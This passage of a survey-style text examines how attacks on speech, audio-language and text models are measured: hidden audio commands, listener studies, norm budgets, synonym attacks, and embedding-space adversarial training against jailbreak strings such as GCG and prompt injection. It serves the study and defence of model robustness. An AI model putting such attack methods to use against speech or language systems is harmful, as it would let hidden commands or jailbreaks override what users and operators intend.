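In one listening test, 22 people typed out what they heard in original recordings and in versions altered to contain hidden phrases. Nobody made out the hidden phrases. The listeners made mistakes on both sets because the texts were difficult and none of them were native English speakers. Their word error rate (inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions.

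Schönherr and colleagues had a separate group of 30 people rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100, and excluded three of them for unreliable answers. Listeners rated audio perturbed using hearing thresholds clearly higher than audio perturbed without them, but they usually rated the originals higher still. The altered versions often scored close to the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birds. The perturbations left the speech as easy to understand as before, but listeners who could compare the versions usually heard a difference.

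Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a newer recogniser that uses a neural network throughout, with 1,000 clips of audiobook speech and a different target sentence for each. Lingvo output the exact target for all 1,000 altered clips, although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. They then recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed simple checks, and asked the rest to listen through headphones. For comparison, they attacked the same clips with Carlini and Wagner's method, which does not use masking.

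| Question | Unaltered clip | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Are this clip and the original identical? (answered yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which clip sounds more natural, this one or the original? (chose the original) | – | 66% | 82% |

Listeners who heard a single clip reported noise in 23% of clips with a masked perturbation and 19% of clips with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they could compare the altered clip with the original, they correctly identified the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Masked perturbations were therefore close to imperceptible only when listeners did not have the original for comparison. Most listeners heard the perturbations made without masking, so Carlini and Wagner were too optimistic that keeping peaks small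 would make a perturbation hard to hear, at least for this recogniser.

### Whether hiding costs the attacker accuracy

Masking rules out some perturbations that a norm would allow but permits much stronger ones under loud sounds, so its effect on the attack's success is hard to predict.

Schönherr and colleagues found that hearing thresholds made their attack much less successful. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's target, so a low rate means a successful attack. The rate was 1.43% without the thresholds and 64.29% with them, even with a margin of 20 dB. Aligning the target phrase better with the timing of the original reduced the 64.29% to 36.43%. With no margin, the rate was 138%, which is possible because Kaldi output many extra words. These runs stopped after 500 iterations, while the runs with success rates of 91% to 98% could take up to 5,000, so part of the increase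 in errors is due to a slower search.

When Qin and colleagues fed the files directly to Lingvo, masking did not reduce the attack's success. In a simulated room with echoes, both these masked perturbations and Carlini and Wagner's failed every time. Perturbations designed for such rooms succeeded 62.96% of the time, but only 49.65% after Qin and colleagues refined them with masking. People still heard noise in 83% of the refined clips, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones.

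*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compares an attack that limits the L2 norm with one that uses masking. The abstract reports that masking improved the SNR and made the attack less accurate, but the main results show the opposite. With masking, the mean SNR fell from 22.74 dB to 7.06 dB, while the share of attacks that found a working perturbation was almost the same, at 94.5% and 95.5%. Among the versions built to survive room echoes, masking lowered the word error rate in simulated rooms from 36.5% to 26.4%. With a real loudspeaker and microphone, the rate rose from 94.8% to 97.4%, but this difference matters little because neither version ever produced the full target phrase.

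The evidence that masking weakens attacks is therefore mixed. It seems to weaken them most when they are already difficult, because they have few iterations or must survive echoes, but the three studies attacked different recognisers, so their results are hard to compare.

The listening test by Ettenhofer and colleagues gives clearer evidence against SNR as a measure of what people hear. Their masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power, relative to the original, as the L2 ones. Yet people judged 36% of the masked clips to be clean, compared with 14% of the L2 clips and 82% of the originals. The test was small, with 25 colleagues and friends each judging two clips of every kind on their own devices.

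Schönherr and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Removing the 20 dB margin reduced the average amount by which the noise exceeded the hearing thresholds from 5.49 to 3.05 dB, which should make the noise harder to hear. But the SNR of their successful examples fell from 21.8 to 19.4 dB, which suggests more noise.

### Budgets for current speech and audio-language models

Some recent attacks still use budgets that don't account for masking. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say that L_p bounds match audibility poorly, and they require an SNR of 20 dB instead. This budget scales with the level and length of the recording, but it is still a relative L2 budget. The L2 perturbations of Ettenhofer and colleagues had an average SNR slightly higher than 20 dB, and listeners judged only 14% of those clips to be clean, so a 20 dB budget doesn't guarantee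 that people will miss the noise.

Xie and colleagues attack speech recognition while someone is still talking. Their system processes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and produces a three-second perturbation to play over them. They calculate the SNR over those three seconds only, so a longer recording does not permit a louder perturbation. At its strongest, the attack raised the word error rate of the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63%.

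When they assumed no processing delay, their attack did more damage than projected gradient descent with access to the whole recording and its correct transcript. They attribute this to the language model's predictions. But an attacker with the whole recording could have used the same perturbations, so the result, like hardness inversion, suggests that the gradient search was weak.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) uses plain L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.1, on a waveform between −1 and 1, to attack Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as well as text. The targeted attack used a noise clip of two or four seconds to make the model output one of three chosen commands, and it succeeded every time in all twelve combinations of command, clip length and budget. The clip contains no speech, so ε limits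 the loudness of the noise rather than the change to a recording.

Their untargeted attack adds one noise pattern to many different speech clips, which is closer to the usual meaning of a perturbation. They compared the model's transcripts with its own transcripts of the clean clips, and used random noise of similar size as a baseline:

| L-infinity budget | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, adversarial noise |
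|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 55% |

At 0.01, the adversarial noise did only slightly more damage than random noise. Oddly, random noise did no more damage at 0.1 than at 0.01. Some of the 21% may come from Qwen2-Audio sometimes adding a phrase such as "The transcript is" to its answers.

Sadasivan and colleagues call their noise stealthy but report no listening test. A perturbation that changed every sample by 0.1 would be as strong as speech with an RMS level of 0.1. They also played the noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. In that setting, the volume control determines how loud the noise is in the room, because ε limits only the sample values in the file.

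Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use an even larger budget in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*. They allow each sample of a spoken question to change by up to 0.2 and aim to keep the question intelligible. If every sample changed by that much, the perturbation would have twice the amplitude of speech with an RMS level of 0.1, giving an SNR of −6 dB. Intelligibility is a much weaker standard than inaudibility. Participants in the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues correctly transcribed every version of a recording, including one made with an attack whose clips listeners judged clean only 2% of the time.

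### What ε measures in an audio paper

An audio ε can refer to several quantities. Ordinary 16-bit files store samples as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so a budget of 0.01 on the scale from −1 to 1 is about 328 in such a file. Carlini and Wagner represent audio as 16-bit values. Qin and colleagues increase their L-infinity budget for simulated rooms by 300 or 400 without naming a unit, but they almost certainly mean 16-bit steps, which makes the increases about 0.009 and 0.012 on the scale from −1 to 1.

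A budget can also limit changes to a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Dingeto and colleagues use one L-infinity budget for changes to the waveform and another for a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands roughly follow human hearing, and the two numbers are not comparable.

Spectrograms often store the logarithm of the energy, so adding a fixed number multiplies the energy by a fixed factor. If the logarithm is to base ten, a change of 0.2 is always 2 dB, whether the sound at that frequency is loud or quiet. In the waveform, by contrast, a change of 0.2 may be fairly faint under a shout but drown out a whisper. An altered spectrogram may also not correspond to any real recording, because its windows overlap and the values in neighbouring windows must be consistent.

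### Sounds placed before the recording

Norms compare two lists of the same length, so they cannot directly measure a change that makes a recording longer. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a 0.64-second sound to the start of speech clips to stop Whisper, a family of speech recognisers, from transcribing them. They made one sound for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound made its model output no text on more than 97% of the test clips. Random audio of the same length had no such effect.

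The attack inserts 0.64 seconds of sound before the speech and limits the amplitude of that sound to 0.02. This is an L-infinity limit on the inserted segment, and the speech after it does not change. The norm of the whole change depends on how the two recordings are lined up. If 0.64 seconds of silence is added to the start of the original, the L-infinity norm is at most 0.02 and the L2 norm is at most 2.02. If both recordings start at the same moment, the speech is out of step by 0.64 seconds, and almost every sample differs by an amount that depends on the speech rather than the attack.

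SNR does not help either, because the original has no signal where the new sound plays, and so almost nothing to mask it. Raina and colleagues call the segment imperceptible because it is short and quieter than typical speech, but they also expect it to sound like static. A listener might not find a short burst of static suspicious, but could still hear it.

Their evidence that the segment is quiet also has a problem with units. They read the segment's power from a mel spectrogram as below about 1.5 dB, and the power of speech as between 1 and more than 3.5 dB. Speech varies by far more than 2.5 dB, so these numbers are probably values on the spectrogram's logarithmic scale. If that scale uses base-ten logarithms of power, a difference of 1 is 10 dB.

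## Why text tokens have no small perturbation

A norm budget can stand in for "a change too small to matter" only if the inputs can change in very small steps, and a small enough step goes unnoticed and leaves the right answer unchanged. Pixels and audio samples come close enough to meeting these conditions, because a step too faint to notice can still change a model's output when an attacker applies it to thousands of coordinates at once.

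Text meets neither condition. The smallest edit changes a whole character or token, and there are no intermediate values between one word and the next. *Fall of Giants* (2021) notes that adding an integer to a word, as in "dog" + 1, has no meaning. There are three obvious ways to turn text into numbers and apply a norm to them, but each fails for a different reason.

### Token indices and one-hot vectors

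Token indices are only labels, so a small change in an index is not necessarily a small change in the text. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the indices of "Hello" and "hello" differ by 15,877. Shuffling the indices and reordering the model's internal tables to match would change almost all such distances without changing the model's behaviour.

One-hot vectors remove the arbitrary order. Each token becomes a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a token turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so two coordinates change by 1 each. For k replacements at different positions,

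‖δ‖₀ = 2k, ‖δ‖₁ = 2k, ‖δ‖₂ = √(2k), ‖δ‖_∞ = 1.

| Tokens replaced | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

When tokens are encoded as one-hot vectors, the L0, L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation depend only on the number of replaced tokens. This number is the Hamming distance, the count of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. An L2 budget of 4, for example, allows up to eight replacements. An L-infinity budget below 1 forbids every change, and a budget of 1 or more lets the attacker replace the whole text.

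When tokens are encoded as one-hot vectors, the smallest possible change is to replace one token with another, which has an L2 norm of about 1.41 for every pair of tokens. "Good" is therefore as far from "great" as it is from "bad". A vector with 0.5 in the place for "good" and 0.5 in the place for "bad" satisfies the box constraint, but it doesn't correspond to any token and so can't be written as text.

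Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) also conclude, in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, that the image norms do not carry over to text. They argue that replacing a word with one close in meaning can give the same L0 distance as replacing it with its opposite. Their objection to L-infinity, that an altered word may be missing from the model's dictionary and so have no vector, is weaker because it depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2's tokenizer can represent any string, but L-infinity is still useless on GPT-2's one-hot vectors.

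### The gaps between embeddings

Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so an attacker with access to them can shift them by any amount. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens fills only 50,000 points of the embedding space, and the other points don't correspond to any text.

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, with "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1.2). The nearest other token to "good" is then at distance 1. Three cases follow for a ball around "good":

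- With a budget below 0.5, the ball contains no other token, and rounding any point in it to the nearest token gives "good" again.
- With a budget between 0.5 and 1, the ball still contains no other token. Some of its points, such as (0.7, 0), do round to "great", but "great" itself lies outside the budget.
- With a budget of 1 or more, the ball contains "great", and from 1.2 it contains "bad" as well.

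If r is the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding, a perturbation smaller than r/2 leaves the vector closest to the original token. Between r/2 and r, the vector can move closer to another token but can't reach that token's embedding. An attacker who has to submit text therefore can't change the token with a budget below r.

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) trains a model to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It represents each word as an embedding of 256 numbers, rescaled so that a typical embedding has a length of about 16. An L2 budget of 5 for the whole review worked well. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, this budget would move each word's embedding by about 0.3.

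The nearest neighbour of "great" in the trained models had a cosine distance of 0.159 (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). If both vectors have the typical length, they are about 9 apart, so the ball contains no other word even if the whole budget is used on "great". After a shift of 0.3, the nearest word is always still "great", but a shift of 5 could just reach the region where a neighbour is closer.

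A larger ball around a word's embedding includes other words, but they may not have similar meanings. Before Miyato and colleagues applied their training method, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", closer than "excellent". "Good" and "bad" describe the same nouns, so a model that learns from context gives them similar vectors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists other such neighbours, including "east" and "west", "fast" and "slow", and "English" and "Australian". A token also has only one embedding, even if it has several senses.

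### What a count of changes leaves out

The Hamming distance is at least easy to interpret, but no limit on the number of changed tokens can separate edits that preserve meaning from edits that reverse it. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" replaces one word and reverses the meaning. "Nobody survived the crash" and "The accident killed everyone" differ at all four positions, the largest possible distance for sentences of that length, yet they describe the same event.

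Many words in a longer text can be changed with little effect on human readers. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) replaced about 10% of the words in reviews, emails and news articles with near-synonyms. On the reviews, one neural network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2%, while people classified the altered texts about as well as the originals and rated their writing quality similarly.

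Small edits can also change what counts as a correct output. Roth and colleagues describe an attack by Wallace and others that changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F" in the input to an English-to-German translation system. The system then gave the temperature as 22°C. That is wrong for both sentences, but the original translation is no longer correct either, so a test that only checked whether the output had changed would count even a correct translation of the new sentence as an error.

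Readers can also notice a change when only a few characters or words differ. A misspelling stands out, but a reader who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect a well-chosen synonym, just as listeners struggled to detect masked noise without the clean recording. Some characters look identical on screen although a computer stores them as different symbols, so swapping them can be invisible even though the change is not numerically small. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) therefore goes too far in calling both character and word perturbations obvious. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) describes the usual compromise, in which researchers accept that people can see the change and require only that the meaning stay the same.

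DNA shows that the difficulty comes partly from language and not only from discreteness. A gene is a sequence written in a four-letter alphabet. Cells read the letters in groups of three, and several groups can code for the same building block of a protein. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore set the distance between two sequences to zero if they code for the same protein and to infinity otherwise. Within that rule, they changed 9–10% of the letters on average and cut a network's accuracy at recognising mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%. The genetic code defines which substitutions are equivalent in this sense, but English has no comparable table of equivalent substitutions.

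### One character, several tokens

The number of edits also depends on whether they are counted in characters, words or tokens. People edit characters and words, but a language model receives tokens, and a tokenizer may split a slightly altered word into quite different tokens.

GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it forms tokens, so no token contains both. It represents "The film was great fun" as five tokens, one for each word (a space belongs to the word after it). Changing one letter gives "The film was gr3at fun", which most people can still read. The tokenizer splits "gr3at" into "gr", "3" and "at", so the sentence now has seven tokens, and "fun" moves from fifth place to seventh.

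If a one-character misspelling turns a five-token review into seven tokens, the Hamming distance between the two versions is undefined because their lengths differ. Padding the shorter version with two blanks can give a distance of four. Replacing "great" with "bad" reverses the review's verdict but gives a distance of only one. Edit distance handles the shift in position better, but it still requires choosing whether to count characters, tokens or words.

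### Where embedding budgets make sense

An embedding budget poorly describes what someone can do to a text, but it can be useful in training. To make their classifier more accurate on ordinary reviews, Miyato and colleagues trained it on the worst perturbation that a linear approximation could find within the budget. This cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant that can also learn from unlabelled reviews cut it to 5.91%. Random noise of comparable size helped less, with corresponding error rates of 7.20% and 6.78%.

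They did not present this as a defence, noting that a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word" and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They also had to fix the scale of the embeddings, because the model could otherwise have learned vectors so long that a perturbation of 5 would be negligible. Unlike pixel values, embedding values have no fixed range, so the same ε may be large in one model and trivial in another.

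Embeddings also help attacks search for a change to the text itself. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that one can compute a gradient with respect to a word's embedding, though not with respect to the word. Roth and colleagues explain how attacks use this to estimate the effect of replacing a word, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the new embedding and the old. If the gradient at "good" in the two-coordinate example is (2, 3), the estimated rise in loss is 2 for "great" and 3.6 for "bad".

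The estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole jump between two words, which Roth and colleagues think is probably false in most cases. Some attacks therefore use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. These attacks don't need an embedding budget, because the result is text and can be judged as text.

Optimising the embedding freely and rounding it to a real token at the end works less well. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that even the nearest real tokens are often so far from the adversarial embedding that rounding to one removes its effect. Rounding undid the perturbation in the review classifier because it was too small, whereas here the perturbation may be large but no token is close enough to the adversarial embedding to have the same effect.

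Someone who holds a model's weights can attack it through its embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) makes this case for openly released models, whose users can feed in any vectors they like, while commercial services usually accept only natural language. It describes such attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks through text. But it is hard to see what ε should limit, because nobody reads the embeddings and the attacker has no need to keep the change small. The attacker could also retrain the model.

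### Whether the robustness carries over to text

Training against text attacks is slow because each training step requires a search through combinations of tokens. To avoid this search, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024) perturbed the embeddings of harmful requests and trained language models to refuse anyway. They reported that this was orders of magnitude faster and that the resulting robustness can extend to attacks made of real tokens.

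A token's embedding is the model's embedding matrix multiplied by the token's one-hot vector, so replacing a token is also a shift in embedding space. If the ball around each token's embedding contained all the others, a model that was robust throughout the ball would also be robust to every replacement. This would be harmful in a film-review classifier, which would have to give the same verdict after "good" became "bad". A model that should refuse harmful requests however people word them can tolerate a much larger ball, as long as it doesn't start refusing harmless requests.

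Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a proof for a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. Their upper bound on the model's error under attack contains the term

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where ε is the embedding budget in training, ρ is the size of the later attack on the inputs, M of the N examples in the prompt are under attack, and the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger ε makes this term smaller if the singular values stay the same. They call this a clear explanation of why the training works. But the inputs in their proof are real-valued vectors, which the attacker shifts by up to ρ in L2. The proof connects one continuous space with another and leaves out the step to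 discrete tokens.

Researchers trained six language models with an L2 budget of 0.05 for each token, then attacked them with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to a request. The attack success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. With a different token attack, the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose slightly, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

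The training also made the models less useful. When another model compared their answers with an older reference model's, Vicuna-7B's win rate dropped from 77% to 37% and Mistral-7B's from 91% to 16%. Some of the apparent robustness may come from the models giving worse answers to everything.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, provide the strongest evidence that robustness in embedding space can fail to carry over. They tested Llama3-8B after embedding-space training against GCG and against fluent requests that a separate language model had generated:

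| Training of Llama3-8B | GCG success | Fluent-request success |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 98% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 88% |
| Perturbed embeddings and generated requests | 8% | 32% |

The embedding-trained model resisted nearly all the optimised strings but failed against most of the natural sentences. A larger budget would not have helped, because Hu and colleagues had set ε to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. The ball formally contained every text of the same length as the training prompt, but the search evidently did not find the perturbations that correspond to ordinary rewording. Adding generated requests to the training data helped far more, though the model still complied with fewer harmless requests than it had before any adversarial training.

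Combining the two kinds of attack does not by itself close the gap. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with token attacks, but in tests by Hu and colleagues, its version of Llama3-8B still complied with 77% of the fluent requests. After Kuleshov and colleagues trained the gene classifier on perturbed embeddings, its accuracy under letter substitutions rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, but it still misclassified about two thirds of the sequences.

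Researchers have mostly accepted this weakness because the alternative, training on discrete attacks, takes a lot of computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as often impractical. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless did it in *SecPO* for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in documents or web pages that an AI agent reads. Such an attacker can change the text but not the embeddings. They searched for strong text injections during training, which reduced the success of three attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with an earlier defence trained on fixed templates.

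## What takes the place of a norm for text

No norm separates harmless changes to a text from harmful ones, so researchers give the attacker a list of conditions instead of a single budget. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, count an altered text as a successful adversarial example only if it fools the model and meets every condition that the threat model calls for. They sort the conditions into four kinds, and for each they give a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

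- Semantics: the meaning stays the same. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" breaks this condition.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors. "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- Overlap: the two texts share most of their characters or words. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" breaks it.
- Non-suspicion: readers don't suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks it, because "gonna" is centuries too modern.

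The conditions that matter depend on the attacker's situation. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text, but a pirated PDF can look altered. Preserving meaning is not always the right condition either. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer for a model that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English.

### Edit distance

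Edit distance is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Suppose an attacker inserts "new" into "The film was great fun":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | film | was | great | fun | – |
| Altered | The | new | film | was | great | fun |

Counted in words, the edit distance is 1. A comparison position by position finds a difference everywhere after the first word, five in all.

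A program finds the distance by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of one text and the first j items of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min(D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c),

where c is 0 if the two latest items match and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or match. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning i items into nothing takes i deletions.

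When insertions, deletions and substitutions are all allowed, the edit distance is called the Levenshtein distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* notes that it is a metric, so the distance is the same in both directions, and going from one text to another through a third never takes fewer edits than going directly. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, also consider attackers who may use only some of the operations, which can make the distance depend on direction. For example, an attacker who may only delete can turn "not great" into "great" by removing one word, but cannot turn "great" into "not great".

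The result also depends on what one counts. Changing "great" to "gr3at" is one edit in characters or words but three in GPT-2's tokens.

A budget of one character allows "The fillm was great fun", which readers correct without effort, but it also allows "The flight leaves at 9.15" to become "The flight leaves at 9.45", which should not be allowed because it changes the meaning.

### Limits on words and their replacements

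Many attacks replace whole words, so researchers often cap the share of words that may change. A cap of 15% rightly allows replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", a change of one word in ten. That change was enough to make BERT, a widely used text model, classify the review as positive. But the same cap allows replacing "hardly" with "just" in "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", which changes one word in eight and turns the criticism into praise.

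The strictness of such a cap also depends on the length of the text. At 15%, an attacker can't change any words in a six-word sentence but can change 30 words in a 200-word review.

A stricter rule also limits what may replace each word. The replacement may have to come from a thesaurus such as WordNet, or from the word's neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary embeddings put "good" close to "bad", so attacks often use counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to push synonyms together and opposites apart. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings u and v. If both have length 1, then

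‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

As Morris and colleagues note, a minimum similarity is therefore the same as a maximum L2 distance. A similarity of at least 0.5 means a distance of at most 1, and at least 0.9 means at most 0.45. The synonym rule thus defines an L2 ball in a space built for the purpose, and only the real words inside that ball are allowed as substitutes.

A rule that allows synonym substitutions rightly lets "a dull film" become "a boring film", but it also allows bad substitutions when a word has several senses. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". In another review, it replaced "possession" with "property", although *Possession* was the title of the film.

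### Conditions on the whole sentence

Attacks commonly compare whole sentences using an encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a vector, and require a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and the altered text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) lists attacks that require 0.5 and one that requires 0.8, all with the Universal Sentence Encoder. In one long, hostile sentence from a film review, replacing "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror" gave a similarity of 0.96, and the review stayed hostile. Changing "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" gave 0.93, which also passes both thresholds, although the people and the action are different.

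Replacing one word also moves the vector less in a long text than in a short one. TextFooler reduces this problem by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change.

Grammar is easier to check automatically. LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, applies thousands of hand-written rules, and an attack can use it to reject any change that adds an error. Fluency checks use a language model instead. Morris rejected a replacement if its log-probability under GPT-2 was more than 2 below that of the original word. With natural logarithms, the new word must be at least about a seventh as likely as the original. Both kinds of check should allow "Shall I liken thee to a summer's day?", but neither gives a reason to reject "a winter's day", which is just as grammatical but changes the meaning.

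Testing for non-suspicion requires human judges or a model trained to imitate them. Morris and colleagues propose mixing real and altered texts, asking people which is which, and accepting an altered text if no more than a set share of them call it computer-altered. This test can miss changes in meaning. A reader who never saw the original, "The acting is superb", would accept "The acting is dreadful" as readily as "The acting is excellent". Whether a text looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

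### How two synonym attacks fared with people

Morris and colleagues used these conditions to examine TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that were claimed to preserve meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion. They used TextFooler against BERT and GeneticAttack against an older kind of network, on film and business reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten people about each.

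Morris and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the changes preserved the original meaning. They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had instead asked how "similar" the two texts were, but people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

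LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. For example, "a" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

On the shortest reviews, people correctly told TextFooler's examples from real texts 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They still mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones.

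Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum between sentences at 0.98. They also added LanguageTool as a filter but left the search method unchanged. The table compares the attack on BERT before and after these changes.

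| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold caused most of the decline. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, removing it raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check to only 11.6%. People also found the new examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time.

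The thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that it had a better search method. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same conditions, GeneticAttack's had a slightly higher success rate, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. But it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model.

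They conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning. That seems right for these attacks, but the low success rates don't show that few harmful rewordings exist. A threshold of 0.98 probably rejects many good paraphrases along with the bad ones, and swapping single words produces only a small fraction of what a person could write.

### A larger study of readers

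Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 people. All nine had fooled a model that classified film and business reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw altered and unaltered reviews of up to 50 words one at a time, labelled each one, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

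| Texts | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered reviews, the figure Dyrmishi and colleagues stress, and to 11% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%.

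People labelled reviews altered by four of the nine attacks, including IGA and TextFooler, about as well as the originals. With BAE and CLARE, they did little better than chance. These two attacks use a language model to find words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits most sentences in which "wonderful" does. This may be why BAE's reviews aroused less suspicion than most while keeping their original labels less often. TextFooler's examples had failed the meaning test of Morris and colleagues, which shows that keeping the label is a weaker standard than keeping the meaning.

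Dyrmishi and colleagues found that reviews with more changed words looked more suspicious and less clear, but they found no correlation between the number of changes and how well people labelled the reviews. A cap on the share of changed words therefore limits how odd a review looks but does little to preserve its label, at least up to the 40% of words they studied.

One of their findings is probably reversed. They report that people saw more grammatical errors in the texts they took for human-written, and conclude that errors don't arouse suspicion. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "No" meant that the person saw errors. People judged 73.0% of texts in the "No" column computer-altered and 44.6% in the "Yes" column. If the columns hold the answers to that question, errors did make people suspicious, as one would expect. Misreading the columns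 would also explain why people seemed to find fewer errors in heavily altered texts, where an automatic checker found more.

### Fooling the similarity score

When an attack uses an encoder to check whether the meaning has been preserved, either the encoder or the attacked model can be wrong. In the example of the two men sitting down, the attacked model had to classify whether the sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side". After the change to two women standing, it correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. The usual procedure would still count this as the model's failure, because its answer changed while the encoder's score stayed high. Morris calls a case that fools the similarity measure a second-order adversarial example.

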